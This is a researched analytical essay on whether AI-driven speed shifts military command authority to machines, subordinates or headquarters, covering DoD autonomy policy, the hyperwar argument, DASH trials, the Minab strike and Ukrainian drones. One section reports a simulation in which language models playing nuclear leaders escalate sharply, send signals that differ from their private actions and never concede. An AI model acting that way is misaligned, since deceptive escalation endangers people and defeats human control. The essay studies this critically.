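# Hyperwar and decision speed: does AI move command authority to machines or to subordinates?

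## Command authority, delegation and the time available to decide

A warship's radar picks up what appears to be a missile heading for the ship. A fleet headquarters ashore or the ship's captain could give the order to fire at it, or the ship's defensive system could fire without waiting for either. There is little time to decide, and a mistake could destroy the ship or, if the contact is actually an airliner, kill everyone on the plane.

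Command authority is the recognised right to direct military forces and decide what they do. Military thinkers disagree about who will exercise it as weapons and software get faster. John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, argued in 2017 that people would no longer take part in most command decisions, a condition they called hyperwar. The strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, in *I, Warbot* (2021), accepts much of this argument for tactics but resists it for strategy. Other writers expect time pressure to favour trusted human subordinates, or expect automation to strengthen headquarters or the people who design the systems.

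### Command, intent and the decision cycle

Armed forces divide authority among echelons, the levels of a hierarchy that runs from small units up to national command, and how much each echelon decides for itself varies. Kikuchi (2024), in *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, contrasts centralised command, where one senior headquarters issues detailed instructions, with decentralised command, where orders are short and subordinates respond to events themselves. Kikuchi cites the historian Martin van Creveld's point that centralising decisions gives commanders more certainty but leaves "less certainty at the bottom", and that delegating decisions requires commanders to accept knowing less.

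Under mission command, a doctrine that descends from the Prussian and German armies, superiors state the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. The core of such an order is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. Kikuchi explains that subordinates typically need to grasp the intent of the commander two echelons above them so that they can keep acting sensibly when the plan or the radio fails. The intent also sets the limits within which they may act. For example, if a captain knows that the fleet commander wants to keep a strait open without a clash with a neutral neighbour, the captain has some basis for judging a doubtful radar contact that the orders did not cover.

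The usual model of decision-making is the OODA loop of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist, which repeats four steps: observe, orient (make sense of the observations), decide and act. In *Mission (Command) Complete*, McGiffin (2024), a US Army captain, points out that the loop has no step for communication. This hardly matters for one person acting alone, but when the sensor, the staff and the gun are in different places, passing information between them takes time and limits how soon anyone can decide. McGiffin describes a chain of five steps alongside the loop: sensors collect information, communicators relay it, processors analyse it, a decider picks a course of action and effectors carry it out. All five happen inside a single tank, whereas in a fleet they are spread over hundreds of kilometres.

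Speed in this sense is relative to an opponent. In *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024), where C2 means command and control, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan wants AI to speed up one's own decision loop and to cause friction and confusion in the enemy's. He expects AI to help most with observing and orienting, the steps that come before a decision.

### Formal and real authority

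An officer can hold the right to decide without controlling the decision. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A superior with formal authority can lose real authority to a subordinate who knows much more than she does. If their aims are similar enough, she does best to approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because her own guess would probably be worse.

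In their model a superior and a subordinate look for a project worth carrying out, and at first neither knows what any project would yield. The superior finds out with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. A superior who has found out picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. One who has not approves the subordinate's favourite, worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the subordinate's choice serves her. Her expected payoff is

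*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her own enquiries.

The first term covers cases where she has both formal and real authority, and the second covers cases where the subordinate actually decides, even though the organisation chart still gives her formal authority.

A captain who must approve every shot but sees only a symbol marked "hostile" and cannot check it has an *E* close to zero. The captain gives the order, but real authority lies with the defensive system.

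The gap between *α* and 1 is one way to express the principal-agent problem, the risk that a person or machine does not carry out a task as the one who assigned it wanted. In Aghion and Tirole's account, the gap comes from the subordinate's private benefits, such as better career prospects or less work. A fire-control computer has no private benefits, and its gap would come from faulty sensors, unsuitable training data or a badly specified aim. One of Aghion and Tirole's main reasons for delegating also fits people better than machines. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more incentive to gather information, but the superior loses control.

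Urgency enters the model through a superior who can start checking only when a proposal arrives, and who loses profit for as long as she delays. Let *T* be the time for which the project would stay profitable and *h* the rate at which checking initially turns up an answer. If one leaves out the discounting of future profits, she approves without looking at all when

*hT* ≤ *α*/(1 − *α*),

that is, when time is short or the subordinate's choices suit her well. Aghion and Tirole's general result is that a superior is likelier to rubber-stamp the more urgent the decision. They had the life cycle of a product in mind, and a missile differs in one respect: a captain loses little by checking until the last useful moment, and everything by checking beyond it. The formula therefore does not carry over as it stands. The direction does, since less time to look means fewer occasions on which the captain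 knows enough to overrule the system.

Part of the remedy is for commanders to get involved early. Aghion and Tirole remark that outside examiners who first see a thesis when it is finished usually have to accept it. Similarly, a captain who has followed the radar picture for an hour before an alarm is better placed to decide than one woken by it.

### Approving, vetoing and setting conditions

People can control a machine that uses force in three ways. The machine may need their approval for each action, it may act unless they veto the action, or it may run without their involvement under conditions they set beforehand. The third arrangement is a form of pre-authorisation, which is permission given in advance for a person or machine to act when set conditions hold.

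The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, “Autonomy in Weapon Systems”* (2023) sets out roughly matching categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that these are based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. There is no agreed international definition.

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and track them, rank them and time the shot.
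- An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in and end the engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- An **autonomous** weapon, the wider category to which supervised ones also belong, needs no further intervention by an operator once someone has activated it.

The difference between selecting a target and setting a condition is subtle. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a target, but not a model of aircraft. So an officer who clears a system to fire at any missile of a given type has set a condition and left the selection to the machine. Such distinctions are easily lost in debate, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

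A veto gives a superior less control than it seems to, for a reason that Aghion and Tirole give in another setting. They describe "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate may start without approval and the superior can halt the work later. Because halting causes a loss of its own, the superior does it only when the expected loss from continuing is large, and lets lesser disagreements pass. A captain who stops a defensive shot puts the ship at risk, so captains will probably use such a veto rarely, even when they have doubts.

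The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require them to approve each shot. Most autonomous weapons need the consent of three senior defence officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The warship's case is exempt because this review does not apply to supervised systems that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they fire at objects and not at people. A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defence can handle. For these defensive systems, the Pentagon has already accepted that a machine may choose the target while a human keeps a veto.

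That policy dates from January 2023. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter what would limit the risks if a revision cut back testing or the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement.

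### Where authority can go

Authority to fire can move to a machine, a human subordinate, a higher headquarters or the system's designers. Designers here are the people who build, train, configure or update the system, inside or outside the armed forces.

Subordinates, headquarters, machines and designers can receive different kinds of authority. A subordinate such as the captain, or a headquarters, can hold both formal authority (the right to fire) and real authority (effective control over firing). McGiffin writes that command authority had to move down the hierarchy in the past because commanders and their staffs were too far from the scouts, troops and ships, and he expects AI to let it move back up. A machine can hold only real authority as long as the rules place responsibility on the people who authorise, direct or operate it, as the U.S. Department of Defense directive does. Designers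 usually have no formal authority over an engagement, but a threshold they chose years earlier may determine what counts as hostile.

A decision can be divided among several people and a machine. A headquarters may write the conditions, an engineer may turn them into software settings, the machine may apply them, and the captain may keep a veto. Working out who decided then means working out whose choice would have changed the outcome.

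### The time-budget rule

The time budget of a decision is the time between detecting a threat or opportunity and the last moment at which acting helps. A decision can sit at a given place only if

time to inform that place + time to decide there + time to transmit the order < time budget.

In this sum, the sensing, relaying and processing in McGiffin's chain count as informing, and the last item is sending the order to whoever or whatever carries it out.

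All figures in the warship example are assumed for illustration. The radar detects the missile 30 km away. The missile takes 100 seconds to reach the ship at 300 metres per second, or about 33 seconds at 900 metres per second. Fleet headquarters needs 120 seconds to learn of the missile, decide and get an order back to the ship. The captain needs 40 seconds, and a machine with pre-authorisation needs 5.

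| Place | Time needed (assumed) | Missile at 300 m/s (100 s) | Missile at 900 m/s (about 33 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet headquarters | 120 s | too late | too late |
| Ship's captain | 40 s | in time | too late |
| Pre-authorised machine | 5 s | in time | in time |

Suppose also that the navy wants each decision at the highest human echelon that can make it in time. Against a very slow missile, headquarters would decide. At 300 metres per second the decision passes from headquarters to the captain, a human subordinate. Only at 900 does it pass to the machine. With these figures the captain's band runs from 250 to 750 metres per second, so a missile could get almost three times as fast without taking the decision out of human hands. Above 6,000 metres per second even the machine would be too late. (A real time budget would be shorter throughout, because the ship's own interceptor also needs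 time to reach the missile.)

The direction in which authority moves therefore depends as much on detection range, headquarters' decision time and communications as on missile speed. If a better radar detects the missiles at 40 km, the time available grows to about 133 seconds for the slower missile and 44 for the faster one. Each decision then moves back up one level, so headquarters can handle the slower missile and the captain the faster one. If software and better links cut headquarters' time from 120 seconds to 30, headquarters can handle both missiles even at 30 km. An enemy can push authority down by attacking communications, because headquarters cannot give the order at any missile speed if the link is down. Kikuchi reports that the US Navy and Air Force adopted mission command partly because they expect China and Russia to attack their communications.

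The rule can also be used to check whether a veto is real. Against the slower missile, the machine could wait until the sixtieth second to fire, which would give the captain time to object. Against the faster one, the captain's objection would come at 40 seconds, after the missile had hit or the defence had stopped it. The objection could prevent the next shot but not the first, so the captain would be supervising in name only.

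Pre-authorisation relieves the time pressure by moving the human decision to an earlier date. The machine uses its 5 seconds only to check whether the conditions hold, while a headquarters may have spent weeks choosing them. But the headquarters has to choose them without knowing the particular case, because nobody writing the conditions has seen the radar contact they will be applied to.

The time available only rules out decision-makers who are too slow. With 100 seconds, both the captain and the machine can decide in time, and a navy could still let the machine fire, perhaps because an earlier launch leaves time for a second attempt. Whether that would be wise depends on how often the machine and the captain each mistake an airliner for a missile, and on how much the captain can learn in the extra seconds.

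## The argument that speed moves decisions to machines

Navies let machines fire at fast missiles because people can't respond in time. Allen and Husain extend that reasoning to nearly all of war. In the book *Hyperwar*, they define hyperwar as conflict in which people make hardly any of the decisions in Boyd's OODA loop, so that a full cycle takes almost no time. In such a war, people give broad instructions, and machines plan, act and adapt, making thousands of decisions without further human input.

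Their argument has four premises:

1. The side with the faster OODA loop wins.
2. People can decide only so fast, can attend to only so much, and tire.
3. Software does not tire, and anyone can copy it cheaply, which gives an almost unlimited supply of tactical, operational and strategic decisions.
4. Rivals will adopt such software, so a country that abstains will lose.

Tactics here means fighting single battles, operations means running the campaigns that link them, and strategy means using force for political ends. Allen and Husain conclude that commanders will supply intent and machines will do most of the rest.

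Husain set some limits on this argument. In August 2017 he told C4ISRNET, a defence news site, that the choice to start a war rests with humans, and that pulling the trigger might still require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict. He warned that giving up too much human control too soon would compromise safety and transparency, but that keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy. He did not explain why starting a war should be an exception if software can supply strategic decisions without limit.

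Husain also had a commercial interest in the answer, because he founded and ran the AI company SparkCognition and was founding chief executive of SkyGrid, its joint venture with Boeing. In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain (2021) offers his company's experiments as evidence that "AI eventually wins", and ends by urging the Pentagon to fund small, innovative companies faster. His commercial interest is a reason to check his evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

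### Whether the faster side wins

Husain claims that a small drone force under AI control could always outmanoeuvre a much larger conventional force at the critical points, and that an enemy with a much slower loop could not respond. According to a summary by NSI, a research company, Allen similarly said in a December 2021 talk that moving quickly through the loop should be critical to American strategy. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, goes further and predicts that any military that keeps people approving or even supervising its machines will lose. His prediction depends on artificial general intelligence, AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do.

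James Johnson, a scholar of AI and warfare, gives the main objection in *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2022). Boyd's "orient" step requires judgement, which draws on experience and context, and speed does not provide it. If a ship's software mistakes an airliner for a missile, a faster loop only makes the ship fire sooner.

Speed matters most when there is little time to decide and the situation is clear. A captain facing an obvious missile attack gains a great deal from a system that reacts in 5 seconds. A headquarters planning a landing for next month gains much less from finishing the plan in a minute instead of an hour, unless the enemy is likely to do something important in that hour. The premise is therefore true of some decisions, but Allen and Husain's argument requires it to be true of most.

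### Human limits and the simulated dogfight

As evidence that tired people decide badly, Husain and Allen write that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman showed that a lack of glucose could make judges rule wrongly on appeals. Kahneman was describing research by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. Their paper, *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), found that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. It recorded breaks, not blood sugar, and could not identify which rulings were mistaken. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. This order could produce at least part of the pattern even if the judges never tired.

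The premise doesn't depend on the judges, since nobody doubts that people get tired or that software reacts faster. A better test is AlphaDogfight, a competition that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in August 2020. Husain reports that AI won 5-1, but DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) gives the score as 5-0. An AI agent from a small company, Heron Systems, defeated seven other companies' agents and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in five straight simulated dogfights.

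The agent had a large advantage besides speed. Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event, called its targeting "superhuman" but told viewers that it had perfect information about both aircraft, as Aviation Today (2020) reported. Pilots never have that in real combat. The trial therefore showed that software can outfly a person when the observing is already done, but it showed little about orientation. DARPA's programme manager wanted to keep the pilot. He hoped that AI would fly the dogfight while the pilot supervised several aircraft and attended to "higher-level strategy".

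### Whether software can supply unlimited decisions

The US Air Force has tested the supply of decisions more directly, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The second, DASH 2, held near Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, covered the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon for a target. Seven teams, six of them from industry, watched crews do this without AI and then had two weeks to build software to help. In the final runs, crews with the software competed against crews without it.

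The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams, with accuracy "on par with human performance". (The Department of War is the new name for the Department of Defense.) Major General Robert Claude, who took part, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software took roughly 8 seconds and the human teams roughly 16 minutes, but he put the number of options at ten for the software and three for the humans, a much smaller gap than in the official account. He added that not all of the software's options would work. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

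In DASH 3, in September 2025, the task was to produce whole courses of action, such as a route for a bomber together with its refuelling and escorts. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems generated these in under a minute, and that 97% of the plans from the best systems were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard. The result is impressive, but it compares the best software with typical human performance. The organisers could not fully simulate weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand. The summer's software had overlooked cloud, and the 97% figure does not show whether the newer tools would have noticed it.

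In both trials people still made the final decision, which takes time. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check one option properly. Checking ten options that arrive in 8 seconds would take 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes crews took to write three of their own. The officer can save that time by approving an option without checking it, but then the software has real authority.

The evidence on operations and strategy is thinner. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Officers used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

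In a game about the Pacific on July 18, a team asked Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw half an hour into play, but one still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

The exercise on July 1 asked trainee Army strategists for a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers, or Donovan's output, and the lead facilitator had to point out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that models like Donovan, by design, cannot reason about situations without precedent.

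That conclusion is too strong. The paper calls its own evidence anecdotal, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, and the students had missed Taiwan too. The deference in the Pacific game is more worrying because it was a failing of the officers. A better model might make it worse, since a busy staff has less reason to check a system that is right more often.

The Taiwan case also shows a weakness in the idea of an infinite supply. A thousand copies of the same model can make a thousand times as many decisions as one copy, but they are likely to share blind spots, so a commander who consults all of them does not get a thousand independent opinions.

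### Whether rivals will force the change

Husain argues that AI is harder to detect, monitor or ban than a nuclear weapon because it is a science, not an object. To show that rivals are pursuing military AI, he lists ten developments from countries including Russia, Turkey, Iran and China. Most are drones, many of them with remote pilots. Husain himself mentions a theory that pilots in Turkey controlled the TB2 drones that flew over Azerbaijan. The list is good evidence that drones are spreading, but much weaker evidence that armed forces are handing decisions to machines.

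The United States and China have at least discussed a limit. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even on Bessent's account, "involved" could mean very little, because it could describe someone who wrote the firing conditions a month earlier as well as someone who approves each shot.

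In *I, Warbot*, Payne doubts that states could verify limits of this kind. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone's owner can replace software that waits for a person's approval with software that doesn't after the inspector leaves. If each side suspects the other of doing this, both have a reason to cheat.

The strength of that reason depends on the decision. A navy that refuses to automate missile defence may lose ships to a rival that accepts automation. A government that lets software start a war may save some minutes, but it risks a war it never wanted, whatever its rival does. So a country could keep some limits out of self-interest, without verifying that its rivals keep them too. Allen and Husain's premises about rivals and speed are both most convincing for short, fast engagements.

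### Payne's line between tactics and strategy

Payne similarly divides decisions by level, expecting machines to take over tactical and perhaps operational ones while people keep strategy. He wants a "firebreak" between them to stop machine decisions from spreading upwards, but he cannot say where it should go. It is hard to place because a tactical decision, such as the warship's decision to fire at a radar contact, may start a war if the contact is a neutral country's airliner.

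He would keep strategy human because he thinks machines lack transformational creativity, the ability to change the rules of a field instead of searching for good moves within them. He also thinks they lack insight into other minds, which strategists need because so much depends on what an enemy leader believes and fears.

The claim about creativity looks weaker after 2026. In October of that year OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the AI invented a completely new construction. Mathematics has fixed rules and a computer can check a proof, whereas a general learns whether a new strategy works only by trying it on an enemy.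 That difference is a reason for caution about any new strategy, whether a person or a machine devised it, but it is no longer much of a reason to think that machines cannot devise one.

Payne's later paper, *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), bears on insight into other minds. It reports a simulation in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that the models did not see, where 125 marks the start of nuclear threats, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 full nuclear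 war.

Nine games were open-ended, with a cap of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline.

| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4's wins against other models | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2's median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |

The deadlines set the final turn of a game, not a limit on thinking time, so a model in a 12-turn game did not have to think faster than one in a 40-turn game. The final turn was known in advance, and a player who is losing on that turn has little reason to hold back. The study therefore does not measure the effect of faster decisions or show that time pressure makes AI reckless. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios'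 other content. The sample is also small, with four games compared against eight.

It does offer evidence about how well models predict an opponent. Payne, who had doubted machines' insight in 2021, now credits them with "rich theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. In the open-ended games, Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts missed the opponent's move by only 85 points on average. The forecasts failed when an opponent's behaviour changed. In one deadline game, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats masked a real strike, but it forecast another threat. GPT-5.2 then chose a final nuclear warning, which the simulation's rule for random accidents turned into full nuclear war. All of these opponents were language models, so the results don't show how well a model would predict a human leader.

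The models' behaviour may now be the better argument for Payne's firebreak. None of them chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing badly. A defence ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have thought it too timid, and might have discovered its mistake during a real crisis.

### The Iran war and the September 2026 hearing

Witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing followed the American war with Iran, and in particular a strike on a girls' school in Minab on February 28, the first day of the war. The strike killed over 150 civilians, most of them children, according to a July letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026).

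The US military has publicly confirmed that it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in the war, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Lacey reports more than 13,000 strikes in 38 days, planned with the help of the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines hundreds of data sources. That averages about one strike every four minutes, but it is not a measure of how long anyone spent approving each strike, since many officers could work at once.

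Responsibility for Minab is less settled. An initial military investigation found that US forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and Democratic senators demanded the findings in July. The full investigation was still unpublished in late September. Officials familiar with it told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI all contributed, according to a summary by Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The evidence for AI's role in the error is therefore those officials' accounts, and the public record on Minab does not yet prove the witnesses' broader claim about human approval.

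If the officials are right, the case fits the hyperwar argument badly. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. Kaine's letter refers to preselected target lists and cites public reporting that an analyst had questioned the entry as early as 2019. The school was a fixed building, so no one had to decide in seconds. An officer who approved the strike from the database would have relied on the same wrong entry as the software, however long the review took. Satellite images showed the playground and the walls separating the school from the base.

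## Whether speed favours human subordinates instead

Time pressure is also an argument for trusting junior officers. If headquarters is too slow, a lieutenant can decide instead. The argument has four steps:

1. Referring a decision upward takes time.
2. An enemy can jam the links to headquarters or destroy headquarters itself.
3. The person on the spot knows things that the network does not contain.
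4. A commander who is short of time should therefore delegate to that person.

Slow referral of decisions up the chain of command and broken communication links are reasons to decide close to the fighting, but a machine could make those decisions there too. The case for a person depends on what someone on the spot knows and on whether a person would carry out the commander's intent more faithfully than a machine.

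### Delay, jamming and destroyed headquarters

In *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, a study for the London think tank RUSI, Watling (2023) writes that data stays relevant for only a limited time. Analysts waste their effort if a report is no longer useful by the time they have processed it. Front-line units have little computing power and few batteries, so much of the analysis has to happen further back. But a headquarters full of analysts and servers is a good target for long-range missiles. Watling wants to scatter the headquarters and give part of the staff's work to AI, although the scattered parts would depend on links that an enemy will try to jam.

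In Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap*, Sidharth Kaushal, also at RUSI, calls Western command systems "inherently fragile" because they process data at central hubs. He expects key decisions to move towards the front as computing improves. In the same article, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, says a command post made of tents, vehicles and antennas "survives minutes" on the Ukrainian front. Kott still wants a higher level to coordinate missiles and cyberattacks that converge on one target from places thousands of miles apart.

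The airfield at Chornobaivka, near Kherson, shows how exposed headquarters can be. In *The Graveyard of Command Posts*, Beagle, Slider and Arrol (2023) count at least 22 successful Ukrainian attacks on Russian headquarters there over eight months of 2022, or about one every eleven days. So "minutes" is an exaggeration, at least for 2022. But as the damage accumulated, the Russians lost much of their ability to coordinate operations west of the Dnieper. By Ukraine's account, one of the attacks killed Lieutenant General Yakov Rezantsev, who commanded an army.

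The headquarters at Chornobaivka ranged from army level down to a single regiment, so moving authority down a few echelons would not have protected it from attack. Ukrainian command posts are exposed too. Nathan Chan, a former US Marine who fought in Bakhmut in 2023, told Defense One's *What the US military can learn from Ukrainian command posts* (2024) that Russian missiles hit his post twice. He survived the second hit because the main charge failed to explode.

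Russian units lost their communications links in February 2026, when the satellite internet service Starlink disabled the smuggled terminals they relied on and the Kremlin cut the troops' access to the messaging app Telegram. CEPA's *Sound of Silence*, by the war reporter David Axe, reports that commanders had been steering newly mobilised assault groups one kilometre at a time by watching live video from the groups' cameras. Without Starlink, the groups got lost. Near Huliaipole, most of a platoon drove an unarmoured truck into the path of a Ukrainian counterattack, and as many as 15 men died. Axe concludes that only mission command is "foolproof" when communications fail.

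The episode is good evidence against steering troops from a distance, but weaker evidence for mission command. The Ukrainians who beat these groups still had strong communications, and the Russians who got lost did not know the ground. Being allowed to use their own judgement would not have helped them work out where they were. Mission command also requires subordinates who are trained well enough to use it, and an army has to train them before its communications fail.

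### What AI could do for junior officers

Junior officers will need some of the help a large staff gives a general if they are to make more decisions. Benjamin Jensen, a scholar of military strategy and US Army reserve officer, argued in 2025 that AI agents (software that pursues a goal with little supervision) can draft plans and do routine staff work. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, he describes testing several staff designs on three scenarios: a blockade, a missile campaign and an island invasion. A design in which people and agents continually revise the plan together did best in all three.

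Jensen's work is a stronger argument for smaller staffs than for delegation. A small headquarters is harder to find and hit, so it may survive and keep its authority. Kaushal's suggestion is more relevant to subordinates, because he thinks a forward command post with AI could plan complex operations that now require a large headquarters.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want detailed data to flow up the hierarchy and short guidance to flow down. Software would organise drone video, reports and sensor readings into databases, then extract the few details each unit needs, while people would keep the authority to decide. For example, a battalion commander would get one message naming the blocked route and recommending another, instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges.

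Software that gives an officer one route instead of 40 updates would save time, but the officer cannot easily tell whether it left out something important, so the software might end up with much of the real authority. Knowledge that the software lacks protects the officer's independence. For example, the officer may have driven the recommended road yesterday and found it under water.

Watling recommends sharing more information between neighbouring units. A corps commander doesn't need to know that some infantry are going left round an obstacle instead of right, but the unit about to see them come round the corner does. When soldiers know where their neighbours are, they can depart from a plan with less risk of obstructing or shooting at one another. Subordinates who make decisions on the spot therefore also need a network, though only a modest one.

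### A lieutenant and a machine with the same orders

In a November 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, Payne called handing decisions to AI "kind of an electronic form" of mission command. He also said that with AI the principal-agent problem is "on steroids".

In *I, Warbot*, he proposes three rules for armed machines, which Salisbury (2021), in *Warbots*, lists in a review of the book:

1. A warbot should kill only those its commander wants it to kill, as humanely as possible.
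2. It should understand the commander's intentions, "and work creatively to achieve them".
3. It should protect the people on its own side, sacrificing itself if necessary, but not at the expense of the mission.

The second rule is close to a definition of mission command. Salisbury explains that the rule also requires the machine to check back with its commander, so that it does not pursue an order to absurd lengths. But checking back takes time and a working link, and commanders delegate largely because they expect to be short of both. A machine that waits for an answer is useless under jamming, so it must understand the commander's intention correctly at the start if it is to act without one.

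Suppose a captain gives a lieutenant and an armed drone the same task of stopping supply trucks on a certain road until evening, so that enemy forces attacking a village run out of ammunition.

The captain can partly predict the lieutenant by imagining herself in his place, and they have probably trained together. Payne thinks a commander loses this kind of empathy when commanding a machine. But engineers can test the drone's software on thousands of simulated roads, which nobody can do with a lieutenant, so the drone may well be more predictable on roads like those in the tests. On an unfamiliar road, the captain has little basis for predicting what it will do, and Payne adds that complex systems can fail in ways nobody anticipated.

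Now suppose the enemy calls off the attack at noon and villagers start to flee along the road in trucks. If the links work, the captain can send new instructions to a hundred drones faster than she can brief a platoon. If the links fail, she can't reach the lieutenant or the drones. The lieutenant knows why the trucks mattered, so he can work out that stopping them no longer helps, but the drones will keep attacking trucks unless someone planned for this case.

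A large language model might draw the same conclusion as the lieutenant, but cheap drones do not carry such models. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, reports that Ukrainian firms train small models that fit on inexpensive chips. These models recognise vehicles and steer towards them. They meet Payne's second rule only in the limited sense that someone has translated the commander's intention into a list of targets.

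Both machines and human subordinates can be fooled. Payne cites software that confidently mistook a picture of a turtle for a rifle, and Watling warns that software trained to find people may miss someone walking under a cardboard box, whom a lieutenant would notice. But CSIS reports that AI can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, so people are not harder to fool in general. Drones are particularly vulnerable because a trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them, and an enemy can take a captured copy apart. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable, unencrypted object-recognition software in that drone's wreckage. Being able to read such software makes it easier to design a decoy.

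A drone is far faster than a lieutenant and never tires. Those advantages are decisive against a fast missile, but a lieutenant who needs another minute to look at some trucks usually has time.

The lieutenant also has a legal duty to refuse unlawful orders, Payne notes, just as his commander has a duty to give only lawful ones. A court can try the lieutenant if he fires on the fleeing villagers, but it can't try a drone, which will refuse only what its designers programmed it to refuse. Payne suspects that responsibility would shift to companies and governments, because a tactical commander who has never studied the algorithm can hardly be held responsible when it does something unexpected. The Pentagon's directive instead keeps responsibility with the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon. Neither view shows that people would commit fewer crimes than drones, since fear and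 revenge lead soldiers to kill civilians and a drone feels neither. The lieutenant's advantage is that he can refuse an unlawful order, and if he obeys it, it is clearer whom to blame.

### Jamming and machines that decide on board

Supporters of hyperwar can reply that jamming favours machines as well. If a drone carries its own guidance, an enemy gains little by cutting its link. The war in Ukraine provides plenty of evidence for this.

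Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes such a drone, which finds its position without GPS by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. It switches from manual guidance to autonomous control for the final approach to the target.

CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. If each drone succeeds or fails independently, the average number needed for one success is 1 divided by the success rate, which is 5 to 10 drones at the old rates and fewer than 1.5 at the new ones. These results fit CSIS's figures of eight or nine drones per target before autonomous navigation and one or two with it.

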